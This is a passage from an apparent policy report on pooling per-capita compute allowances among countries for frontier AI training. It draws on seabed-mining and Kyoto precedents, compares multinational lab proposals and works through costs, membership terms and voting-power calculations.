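The Convention's drafters wanted the Enterprise itself to mine the seabed and to transport, process and sell the minerals. The United Nations' *Annex IV. Statute of the Enterprise* required the member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine. They would lend half the money without interest, in proportion to their contributions to the United Nations budget, and guarantee the Enterprise's debts for the other half. Each state had to deposit promissory notes for its part of the loans within 60 days of the Convention's entry into force. The Enterprise could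 keep all its net income for up to ten years after it started commercial production.

The Convention also required mining companies to supply the Enterprise with the technology they themselves used, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, if it couldn't buy suitable equipment on the open market. The companies accepted this duty as a condition of their own contracts.

The United States and other industrial countries objected to these terms and stayed out of the Convention. The United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed the mining rules to bring them in. The table compares the two versions.

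| | 1982 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| First mine | The Enterprise may mine alone | The Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
| Finance | All members lend or guarantee the cost | No member has to finance any of it |
| Technology | Companies must supply it if the market doesn't | The Authority may ask companies and governments to help the Enterprise buy it |
| Organisation | Own board, director and staff | The Authority's secretariat does the work until the Enterprise becomes independent |

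The 1994 Agreement still obliges governments to cooperate when the Authority asks for help with technology, and to ensure that their companies do too. But the Enterprise must pay commercial prices, and it no longer has a source of money. A company that contributed a reserved area has the right of first refusal if the Enterprise looks for a partner there. If the Enterprise doesn't apply to use the area within 15 years, the company may apply for it, provided it makes a good-faith offer to include the Enterprise. The 15 years cannot begin before the Enterprise is independent.

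In May 2026 the Enterprise consisted of an interim director-general and one research assistant, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026). It had no joint venture, but it had shown mining companies a draft agreement and was in talks with one possible partner. The partner would contribute capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, and the Enterprise would mainly contribute its reserved areas. Some potential partners hesitated because the Authority had not adopted rules for commercial mining.

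The Enterprise can become independent only after somebody applies for a joint venture with it or the Council approves another entity's plan for commercial mining. For a joint venture, the Council must also find that it follows "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) says that many members at the Council's July session still called the Enterprise fundamental to developing countries' participation, and that delegates made progress on several of the mining rules but did not finish them.

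The 1994 Agreement does not explain all of this. Nobody else mines the deep seabed commercially, and an Enterprise with a fully financed mine might well have lost a lot of its members' money. The case shows only that reserved areas have not attracted a partner for the common company in more than thirty years. Frontier models already have many paying customers, so an unused compute allowance might attract a partner much sooner.

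The reserved areas also belong to developing countries as a group, whereas each country would hold its own compute allowance. A country can wait twenty years and still mine the nodules, as long as no one else has taken them.

That last condition has become doubtful. Two of the seven contractors in the reserved areas, those sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, are subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC) and together hold nearly 150,000 square kilometres. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC has applied for American permits covering many of the same areas. The United States never joined the Convention and relies on its own 1980 law, whose standing under international law is disputed. When the Authority began investigating whether TMC was keeping to its contracts, the two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international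 tribunal.

The Enterprise has a similar problem, because applications made outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for it. The interim director-general thinks this could prevent the Enterprise from ever taking part in mining. A compute allowance would be just as vulnerable if a large country could stay outside a compute treaty and train as much as it liked. A developer would then have little reason to offer a poor country chips in return for permission it didn't need.

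### One emissions target for fifteen countries

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries for the years 2008 to 2012. Each of the fifteen countries then in the European Union received the same target, 8 percent below its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Its allowance for the five years was therefore

5 × 0.92 × base-year emissions.

Any of these countries could have used its allowance alone, since its factories and power stations were already emitting. But an equal percentage cut would have been hard on the poorer members. Portugal, for example, had some of the lowest emissions per person in the Union, and its economy was growing quickly.

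Article 4 of the Protocol lets countries fulfil their targets jointly. They add up their allowances, divide the total as they agree, and notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms when they ratify. The agreement lasts for the whole period, so a member can't withdraw its allowance halfway through. A regional organisation that acts jointly with its members can't change existing commitments by admitting new members, and the ten countries that joined the Union in 2004 remained outside the joint target.

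The Union had started negotiating its internal split before the Kyoto conference. Researchers at Utrecht University had proposed a formula that treated three parts of the economy separately. It allowed for growth and better efficiency in heavy industry, allowed for each country's options for cleaner electricity, and let emissions from homes, transport and other sectors converge towards an equal amount per person. Ministers used the results as a starting point for bargaining. In March 1997 they agreed on provisional targets that added up to a cut of roughly 10 percent. After Kyoto set the total at 8 percent, they renegotiated the split and reached agreement in June 1998.

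| | March 1997 | June 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | −30% | −28% |
| Germany | −25% | −21% |
| Denmark | −25% | −21% |
| Austria | −25% | −13% |
| United Kingdom | −10% | −12.5% |
| France | 0% | 0% |
| Spain | +17% | +15% |
| Greece | +30% | +25% |
| Portugal | +40% | +27% |

Portugal's allowance was 38 percent higher than under the equal target, rising from 92 to 127 percent of its base-year emissions, while Luxembourg's was 22 percent lower. The final targets also reflected what governments expected to happen anyway. Germany's emissions had fallen when East German industry collapsed, and Britain was replacing coal with gas in its power stations. These two large countries could accept deep cuts at moderate cost, which left room for other countries' emissions to grow.

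To illustrate the liability rule, suppose two countries have a joint limit of 100 and agree that A may emit 60 and B 40. If A emits 55 and B 44, the total is 99, and both have complied even though B exceeded its share. If A emits 60 and B 44, the total is 104, and the group has failed. Each country is then responsible for its own agreed level, so only B is liable, for its excess of 4. Under the Protocol's compliance rules, B would have to make up that excess in the next period with a 30 percent penalty, or 5.2 in all. Because the European Community was a party to the Protocol, it would have shared responsibility with the member that exceeded its level.

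The group met its target, with emissions from 2008 to 2012 averaging nearly 12 percent below the base year. Austria, Luxembourg and Spain, among others, emitted more than their shares at home and bought credits from abroad to cover the difference. The group's success was partly due to the 2008 financial crisis, which reduced industrial output, and not only to policy.

A compute pool could copy the rule that members may exceed their shares while the total stays within the limit. The rest of the liability clause would be harder to copy, because each country's emissions come from its own territory, but excess computation in a joint training run doesn't belong to any one member. Members would have to agree beforehand on who gives up part of next year's allowance if the run exceeds their combined limit. They could divide the reduction in proportion to contributions or assign it to the member whose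 site caused the overrun.

The Union also differed from a compute pool in that it divided its allowances again after combining them, so Portugal could use its larger share to run its own power stations. Members of a compute pool can't take back permissions they have used for a joint run, so any redistribution has to involve the model, the income from it, or a later run.

### Permission without the means to use it

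The Union used its joint allowance because its members already had what they needed to emit greenhouse gases. The Enterprise had permission to mine but no ships, and most countries with a satellite position have no satellite to put there. A poor country with a compute allowance is in much the same situation as the Enterprise, with permission but not the equipment to use it.

These three cases suggest that a right is more useful if its holder may let a company with the necessary equipment use it, though their markets differ too much to prove that money is the decisive factor. Nauru and Tonga obtained exploration contracts in this way, although neither could have paid for the work alone. But the company that provided the money is now also seeking permits from another government, and neither country has its own ship to continue the work if the company leaves.

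The timing of the 1994 Agreement should also make small countries cautious about promises of help. Negotiators adopted it in July, less than four months before the Convention took effect. It removed the duty to finance the first mine before any government had to deposit its promissory notes, so the Enterprise never received the money. A small country joining a compute pool would be safer if the chips or funds were in place before it committed its allowance.

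## Choosing members and assembling chips, money and staff

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed ways for countries to develop frontier AI together. None of these proposals starts from per-capita allowances. Countries would instead qualify through their money, researchers, chip factories or political reliability, because permission to train isn't scarce today. A global cap would make it scarce, and a populous country with few other resources would then have training allowances that the others lack.

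### Four designs

"Bridge powers" is the term that Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, use for countries with considerable talent, data and computing capacity that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The 29 authors, several of them at Oxford, want these countries to build frontier models jointly. Their central argument is that the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many people will use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users. If m countries split a training cost F equally, and one of them has u users who each cost c to serve, that country pays

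F / m + c × u.

Ten members would each pay $660 million for a training run costing $6.6 billion, the Blueprint's forecast for the leading run of 2028. Each member would still pay the full cost of serving its own users, so the savings are a reason to train a model jointly but not to run it jointly.

The forecast is uncertain, as the authors concede. It starts from a cost of about $480 million for Grok 4 in 2025 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so $6.6 billion may be too high for the final run. But Anthropic's spending of nearly $10 billion in one quarter supports the authors' main claim that no bridge power could afford the continuous research on its own.

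In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a European institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) presents the most recent and by far the most expensive design. Leicht wrote it in June, after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Leicht doubts that governments will ever carry out such a plan, but wants to show what a serious attempt would take.

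| | Abecassis and colleagues | Petropoulos and colleagues | Belfield | Leicht |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Bridge powers, not listed by name | EU and EEA countries, UK, Switzerland, Canada | US, UK, some European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia | EU, Canada and Australia, with others invited later |
| Purpose | Frontier models without dependence on the US or China | Trustworthy general-purpose AI and a European industry | Safe and secure frontier training with a clear lead over rivals | A frontier model that no foreign government can switch off |
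| Hardware | Members' data centres, with a few core sites | New data centres in member countries | Preferably one cluster, in the US | About 3 million new chips in several countries |
| Cost | No total; a leading cluster may cost $21 billion in 2028 | €30–35 billion over three years | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | About $500 billion over four years |
| Left out | US, China and countries without much AI capacity | Countries that are not trusted partners, at least from full membership | China and other adversaries | US and China; other countries may buy access |

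Belfield's cost estimates assume that frontier training runs keep getting much larger, perhaps reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Belfield writes that large algorithmic improvements or advances in distributed training would make the scenario much less compelling. Both have happened to some extent since 2024.

### The permission these groups would hold

The next table shows the allowances of three of these groups, calculated from their populations. Of Belfield's European Union members, it counts only the Netherlands and France, because the paper names them as examples. It also includes India for comparison.

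| | Share of the cap | Runs a year at N = 10 | At N = 20 | At N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI's founding members | 6.9% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Leicht's core group | 6.2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| The same with the UK, Japan and South Korea | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Belfield's partnership | 9.3% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| India alone | 17.8% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.9 |

At N = 10, none of the proposed groups could do a single run. Belfield's partnership would have the great majority of the world's AI chips, most of the leading developers and the company that makes the chips, but it would still need the allowance of about 60 million more people. It could get this by admitting the rest of the European Union or one country such as Ethiopia or Mexico. CERN for AI's founders would need the allowance of about 255 million more people. Indonesia alone could supply this, while Nigeria would need a small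 partner such as Ghana.

At N = 20, every group could do one run without help but would need the same partners for a second. So populous countries would have the most influence under a tight cap, because rich countries couldn't then do a run among themselves.

### What a populous poor country could ask for

Indonesia could not demand the full value of a run from the Europeans, because India, Pakistan, Brazil and others could offer their shares too. At N = 10, India would have almost 0.8 of a run left after doing one itself, enough to fill the European gap and keep nearly half a run. But buyers would also compete. Epoch AI projected about 20 new models above 10^26 FLOP for 2026, and if the cap allowed only ten runs a year, American developers alone might want all of them. African countries would get better terms if they negotiated together, since their combined share would be about 19 percent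 of the cap, or nearly two runs.

Belfield points out that many international agreements are essentially deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries provide access to their genetic resources in exchange for part of the benefits. Belfield leaves open what bargaining power the Global South might have in AI. An allowance would be a fairly clear source of such power, as long as the cap holds and powerful countries obey it.

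Money is the simplest thing to ask for, but a country that only rents out its allowance will be no more capable in ten years than it is today. It could instead insist on research posts for its nationals, training, or a data centre on its territory. A finished run uses up the allowance for good, so a poor member that contributes everything at the start has nothing left to bargain with. Its best protection is that it receives a new allowance every year, so it could make each year's contribution conditional on the posts and training that its partners promised for the year before.

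The members paying for the chips will want a longer commitment. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, and nobody will invest billions in hardware they might not be allowed to use after the first year. A reasonable compromise would be to commit allowances for four years, with the commitment lapsing if the other members fail to meet their obligations by set dates.

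### From signatures to a first run

A pool that collects allowances before it has chips may let them expire unused. If it buys chips first, it may end up with expensive hardware and no permission to train a frontier model on it. The members could avoid both risks by making their commitments depend on one another:

1. They sign an agreement that takes effect only when the signatories' allowances cover one run with some reserve, and their money covers the necessary chips.
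2. They order or rent the chips and hire the leading researchers. Each country keeps its allowance and may sell it if the contracts are not in place by an agreed date.
3. They transfer the allowances to the pool shortly before the run starts.
4. They review the result and decide on the next run, with new members joining on published terms.

In the five-country example, the agreement could take effect with A and B alone. A second run needs all five, so E can hold out for a very good deal as long as no other country can join. But without E the pool is short by only 0.1 percent of the cap. That is the allowance for 8.3 million people, and 102 countries have populations at least that large. If the agreement lets the pool admit any of them, E's refusal will hardly matter. Large members are harder to replace.

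Belfield and Leicht disagree about how firmly members should commit. Belfield suggests a pilot run first, then a new decision for each generation of chips, roughly every one or two years, so that governments gain experience and trust before they spend very much. CERN has grown similarly, building bigger accelerators over time. Leicht expects the United States to lure members away one at a time, for instance by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. Leicht's design therefore has members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure early, in a form that a defector can't take back. They probably differ largely because the United States leads Belfield's project and wouldn't need to break it up. A pool without the United States should lean towards Leicht's approach for its money, but a poor member should be careful about applying it to the allowance, for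 the reasons above.

Members also have to agree on how to admit and remove countries. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest two levels of membership, with cheaper partial membership for countries that join only less sensitive work. An existing member would guide each applicant through the process, as in a digital trade agreement between Singapore and several partners. The project could suspend or expel members for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without authorisation. Partial membership would suit a country that brings a little money, but a country whose allowance makes the training run possible should not accept it.

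### Renting, building or linking

Renting is the quickest way to start. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would cost roughly $200 million, which a group of middle-income countries could afford. But Leicht estimates that a permanent research programme would need $25 billion to rent chips and take over public supercomputers while the project's own data centres were being built.

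Abecassis and colleagues accept renting machines at first but want to move away from it, because a foreign owner could copy the data and algorithms, tamper with the model or cut the project off. They would minimise the use of machines in non-member states and of foreign-owned machines inside member states. Few potential pools can do this at present, because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity.

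To build, a pool must compete with other customers for chips. By the time governments agree, companies will have ordered the current generation. Belfield therefore recommends an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy the next generation before it is available. Leicht expects 3 million chips and their data centres to cost $275–300 billion, or $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. This estimate includes extra for inexperience and haste, and Leicht warns that it could be far off.

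A pool could also link the computers its members already have. Germany's Jupiter, a public supercomputer, has 24,000 AI chips. If each performs like one H100, the machine could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but the scientists who now use it would have to stop their own work. Belfield advises against spreading training over several sites, partly because a model with 1.3 billion weights trained about half as fast that way in one experiment. Newer results with Decoupled DiLoCo greatly weaken the speed objection, but Belfield's other reasons for a single site, security and verification, remain valid.

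All three options depend on American permission, because Nvidia designs most of the chips and the United States can stop their export. Leicht suggests that the members threaten to respond to any block by withholding what American industry needs, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Nvidia would then have a strong reason to lobby for the project. Leicht calls this a very risky bet, since the members would be using up their best bargaining tool. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 article by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, finds such chokepoints valuable in almost every future it considers. This gives a pool a reason to invite the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea even if it doesn't need their allowances.

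### A new laboratory or an existing company

Leicht wants a new company structured like today's leading developers and run by a small group of exceptional researchers. It would buy perhaps half of the industry in the member countries for $25 billion, including teams from firms such as Mistral in France. It would not keep these firms' structures, because none of the firms has reached the frontier and top researchers would not want to join a project that looked like a continuation of them. Each government would appoint a senior official to deal with the company and stay out of the technical work.

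Petropoulos and colleagues would combine in-house teams with outside research groups, which programme directors would choose and fund. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes a narrower "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft manufacturer that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Its laboratory would only pre-train base models and give them away, so that universities and companies could develop them further. That would suit a pool fairly well if its members agree on little except that they need a good model, but they would give up control over who uses it.

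Belfield proposes working with existing developers. A lead contractor could coordinate firms from several countries, as in the F-35 fighter programme. This looks difficult today for a pool without the United States, because the best developers are American and don't need partners. Per-capita allowances would change that, because at N = 20 all American developers together would have permission for less than one run a year. A group with a whole run to offer could probably get several of them to bid for it, and ask each how many of the members' researchers it would train.

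When a hired developer leaves, it takes its equipment and knowledge with it, a drawback that Nauru and Tonga also face with their seabed contractor. A pool should therefore place its own staff in the developer's team from the first day and secure the right to continue from the trained weights. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that developers would resist this, though they might resist less if they had no other way to get permission.

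A new laboratory needs people who have trained frontier models before. Abecassis and colleagues are optimistic because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The count includes any researcher born elsewhere who now has a well-paid job in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would move.

Leicht estimates that moving them would cost $65 billion over four years. About seven founders would receive hundreds of millions of dollars each, around 150 senior researchers would receive $5–8 million a year each, and 3,000 other technical staff would receive enough to replace the company shares they could have had in America. Some of this looks too high. Even at $8 million a year each, 150 researchers would cost $4.8 billion over four years, but the estimate allows $10 billion. The $40 billion for the other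 staff comes to more than $3 million per person per year. A pool that accepted being some months behind the frontier could spend much less.

The project would also need AI systems to do part of the work. Leicht budgets $3 billion for access to foreign coding agents in the first 18 months and notes that Anthropic has already limited the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Once the project had a good model of its own, it would depend less on its competitors.

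The legal form also affects hiring. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take public and private money and set its own employment conditions. EuroHPC, which has this form, started work only ten months after it was proposed. But in a recent year it recruited only 21 people, bringing its staff to 36, and it blamed the slow hiring on a shortage of administrative staff and specialists. Non-European countries can join such bodies only through the EU's research programmes. For Indonesia or Nigeria to be a founder with equal rights, the members would probably need a separate treaty, which takes longer.

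### Who pays

Leicht estimates a cost of $500 billion, about fourteen times that of CERN for AI. Apart from chips, data centres and staff, the largest item in Leicht's estimate is $80 billion to maintain voters' support through electricity subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures. Petropoulos and colleagues propose spending about €25 billion on data centres over three years. At its current rate, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about nine months.

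Neither sum fits a world with a global cap well. Leicht assumes that American companies will keep expanding and that the project has to keep up with them. A cap would limit how far ahead these companies could get through larger training runs, so a pool could stay close for less money. But it would not limit their spending on experiments unless governments counted those too. A pool under a cap would therefore probably need more than €35 billion and less than $500 billion.

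Rich members will have to provide nearly all of the money, because a populous poor country would contribute mainly its compute allowance. Petropoulos and colleagues expect most of the initial money to come from the EU, governments and private partners. Companies that need secure computing, such as drug manufacturers, could invest early. Later the institution could license its models and rent out spare machines. Leicht expects governments to take the early risk and own the company in return. A government that sold its stake too early would lose its investment.

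### What countries have built together so far

The largest joint effort under way is the European Union's plan for seven AI gigafactories, large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid for them. It offered €10 billion in public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The new sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. In mid-November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still put the plan at seven sites and about €30 billion, and estimated that technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (*欧盟委员会主席：计划斥资300亿欧元在欧洲建设七座人工智能超级工厂*, 2026).

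One gigafactory could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, even if its chips were no better than H100s. Together, all seven would have at least 700,000 chips, about as many H100-equivalents as xAI had at the end of 2025. However, €30 billion for 700,000 chips is about $49,000 per chip, half Leicht's figure. Either the EU will build more cheaply than Leicht thinks possible, or the money will buy fewer chips.

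Calling this plan a CERN for AI would be misleading. CERN's members commit for years at a time to financing a common laboratory with its own staff and research programme. The gigafactories will be machines that different companies build and run for many customers. Petropoulos and colleagues complained that the smaller AI Factories that preceded them help start-ups and academics but have no research strategy of their own. The Centre for Future Generations has urged the EU to give RAISE, its programme for AI in science, a central site with concentrated computing and in-house teams. Abecassis and colleagues see the gigafactories more favourably, as hardware that a joint laboratory could later use. This would work if the contracts reserved enough computing time for the laboratory.

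Latin America has tried something much smaller. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence leads Latam-GPT, with contributors from Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and several other countries. They adapted the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, using text they collected from the region. The project presented its first model in February 2026 and had reportedly spent about $550,000. Training even the original Llama model took only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so under most caps such a project would need no allowance. Countries can evidently pool data and expertise cheaply. But a model built on one from 2024 is far behind the current frontier, and Meta controlled the design of the original.

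### Whether a joint laboratory is worth attempting

Many analysts would advise middle powers, which are influential but much weaker than the United States and China, to spend their money on something else. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that the race these countries can win is adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends combining modest domestic models with import deals from several suppliers. Forethought suggests hosting secure data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. One strategy in Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is to align with one of the two AI superpowers, committing fully to its technology in exchange for access and lower costs, and giving up on alliances with other middle powers.

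All these deals carry the risk that the June cut-off exposed. The United States later lifted the restrictions, but the allies had no say in either decision. Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must choose between depending on a foreign supplier and falling behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more moderate argument, that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice by working together.

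Winter-Levy argues that the right strategy depends on how quickly AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is slow and the gap is small, it makes more sense to adopt whatever is available. If progress is fast and the gap is large, exclusion is very damaging, and even an expensive joint project may look reasonable. A cap would presumably slow progress at the frontier, which weakens the case for pooling out of fear of exclusion. It wouldn't weaken the case for members that want a say in how developers build the models.

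Leicht thinks a joint laboratory would be a waste if it ended up a few months behind the frontier, because importing foreign models is cheaper when they are available, and a weaker model won't protect anyone when they aren't. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the members would still gain researchers, data sets and infrastructure. Leicht seems right about models meant for military competition, but hospitals and schools could manage with a model that is a few months behind.

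Some AI safety campaigners oppose the idea of a CERN for AI. They believe the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research, so governments should first agree on limits and then set up inspectors on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the meantime, they argue, a new laboratory trying to catch up would do little for safety. Under a global cap, the limits would already exist, and pooling would only affect who uses the compute still allowed. But the objection has force before there is a treaty, because governments that have just spent tens of billions on a laboratory will be less willing to accept a cap that leaves it idle.

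The poorest countries have a different worry, that capable states will pool with one another and ignore them. The four designs above justify this worry, because they all choose members by what they can already contribute and include poor countries mostly as possible customers or later partners. Even among middle powers, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects differing interests and values to reduce enthusiasm for joint projects, and shifting groups to form for particular purposes. Per-capita allowances would improve the position of populous countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Ethiopia. They would do much less for Sierra Leone or Laos, whose allowances are around 0.1 percent of the cap and which a pool could easily replace. Small poor countries would still depend on a rule requiring every pool to admit them, or on joining a regional group that negotiates for all its members.

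### Early signs of failure

Announced money is a poor measure of progress. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when the EU opened its call in July 2026. Abecassis and colleagues had expected five gigafactories to be supplying chips by 2027. Members should ask for signed delivery contracts with dates, and for the electricity connection that goes with them. If the chips arrive a year late and permission expires annually, the five-country pool loses two runs, a risk that ordinary data centres don't face.

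A member that signs but keeps postponing its deposit is probably waiting for a better offer. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) describes how countries between the American and Chinese blocs profit from being courted by both. Kazakhstan, for example, receives investment from each side. If countries had compute allowances, the United States would be an obvious rival bidder whenever its own allowance fell slightly short of what a training run needs. A pool can limit the damage by charging more to join after a closing date and by keeping a list of replacement members.

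Duplicate national projects are easier to miss, because each one looks like progress. If three members build separate clusters and hire separate teams, they will bid against one another for the same chips and researchers, and each government will want its own cluster to host the joint training run. The pool should track what fraction of its members' new chips is under contract to the joint project. If that fraction falls from year to year, the members are relying on the pool less.

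Unfilled research posts are also a warning sign, because a pool can rent chips within weeks if it has to, but it can't train a frontier model without enough researchers.

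## Dividing votes among members

Members of a pool will sometimes disagree. One may want a model for its hospitals, another may want one for its army, and a third may think the next run is too dangerous to start. A voting rule sets how many votes each member has (its voting weight) and how many votes a decision needs. Together these determine how often a member's votes change the outcome, which is called its voting power and can differ a lot from its weight.

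### Ways of counting votes

Most United Nations agencies give each country one vote. This treats states as formally equal but fits badly with the treaty's per-capita allowances, which start from equal claims per person. If India and Singapore had one vote each, a Singaporean would have about 250 times as much say as an Indian.

Allocating votes in proportion to contributions favours the countries that contribute most. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, finds this rule mainly in development banks and commodity organisations. The rule makes powerful countries more willing to join, but less powerful members face a greater risk of exploitation and tend to comply less.

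Some members of a compute pool would mainly contribute allowances, and others money or chips. If votes depended only on money, Nigeria would have few, even though the project might be impossible without its permission. But counting only allowances could let countries that paid very little decide how to spend other countries' billions.

Votes by population give every person the same weight. Allowances are proportional to population, so votes by allowance give the same result if members commit their whole allowances. But at N = 10, India could do one run of its own and commit only its remaining 0.78 of a run to the pool. Votes by allowance would then give India less than half the weight that votes by population would.

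The geneticist Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that a country's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population. If people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin, one person's chance of deciding a national ballot shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. A citizen of a country with 100 times as many people is therefore one-tenth as likely to decide the ballot. To give citizens everywhere the same influence on the pool, the larger country should have ten times the voting power, not 100 times. India would have about 16 times Singapore's. However, people in one country often share interests and opinions, so their votes are not independent. The more they share, the stronger the case for making voting power proportional to population.

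Under a double majority, a proposal must pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most decisions need the support of at least 55 percent of member countries, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. This prevents either many small countries or a few large ones from deciding alone. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund do less for small members, weighting most votes by financial stake and distributing about 5 percent of the total equally as "basic votes".

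However it weights votes, the pool must also choose what share of them is needed to pass a decision. According to Posner and Sykes, two legal scholars whom Forethought cites, a higher threshold makes decisions slower and harder to reach but leaves fewer countries on the losing side.

### Power in the five-country pool

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures voting power. Imagine that the members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The member whose votes first bring the coalition up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's power is

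(number of orders in which it is pivotal) / (number of possible orders).

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to order five countries. The members' powers always add up to 1.

Suppose that in the five-country example each country has votes equal to its share of the cap (3.4, 2.9, 2.6, 1.0 and 0.7 percent for A to E), and that they join in the order A, C, D, E, B. The running totals are 3.4, 6.0, 7.0, 7.7 and 10.6. A simple majority needs more than 5.3, so C is pivotal. A two-thirds majority needs at least 7.07, which A, C and D just miss, so E is pivotal.

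Under the two-thirds rule, E is pivotal only when it joins fourth and either A or B joins last. That happens in 12 of the 120 orders, which gives E a power of 0.100. The table shows the same calculation for other rules. Its last column shows how many of the 32 ways to divide five countries into supporters and opponents would pass a decision.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
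| One vote each, simple majority | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 16 |
| Votes equal to shares, simple majority | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Votes equal to shares, two thirds | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 8 |
| Square root of shares, simple majority | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 16 |
| Majority of countries and of shares | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 13 |
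| Majority of shares and of money | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 9 |
| Unanimity | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |

With votes equal to shares and a simple majority, D and E have no power, although they hold 16 percent of the votes. Any two of A, B and C have a majority, and none of the three can reach one alone, even with both D and E. Basic votes on the World Bank's scale would not change this, since B and C together would still have 51 percent. The pool would have to distribute about 16 percent of all votes equally before D and E could affect the outcome.

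A two-thirds threshold gives D and E some power, and D has as much as C, which holds more than twice as many votes. But only 8 combinations of members can then pass a decision, instead of 16, so deadlock is more likely. The double majority of countries and shares is a decent compromise here, because it gives D and E a power of 0.100 each and leaves 13 winning combinations.

The row with money assumes that D pays 45 percent of the costs, E 25 percent and the others 10 percent each. D becomes the most powerful member. E pays 25 percent of the costs but gets 5 percent of the power, because its money is decisive only when D is opposed and A, B and C all agree. If E understood this before joining, it would probably ask for a different rule.

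Small changes in wording can also affect voting power. If the treaty said "66 percent" instead of "two thirds", the threshold would fall from 7.07 to just under 7.0. Two more combinations of members could then win, and A's power would rise from 0.267 to 0.333. Negotiators should do this calculation with the real shares before they sign, and again whenever a member joins or leaves.

The index treats every order as equally likely, but some countries are more likely to vote together than others. If A and B never agreed, C would decide far more often than a third of the time under a simple majority. The index also doesn't measure the influence a member has because it could leave. E has some of this influence even though its votes may never change a result, because the five countries need its allowance for their second run.

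### Equal votes at CERN

CERN gives each of its 25 member states one vote. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases their payments on national income. Every three years the Council, in which all members sit, sets the scale of contributions using average net national income over the three latest years with statistics. It can reduce the contribution of a country with a low income per person and cap any member's share of a programme's cost. The table shows some of CERN's listed contributions for 2026.

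| Country | Share of members' contributions | Million Swiss francs | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 251.9 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 185.7 | 1 |
| France | 13.0% | 159.7 | 1 |
| Italy | 9.6% | 118.8 | 1 |
| Estonia | 0.17% | 2.1 | 1 |
| India (associate member) | | 18.9 | 0 |

Germany pays more than 120 times as much as Estonia. The Council adopts the budget if two thirds of the members voting approve it, so the seventeen smallest contributors, who together pay 23 percent of the total, could in principle outvote the eight who pay the rest.

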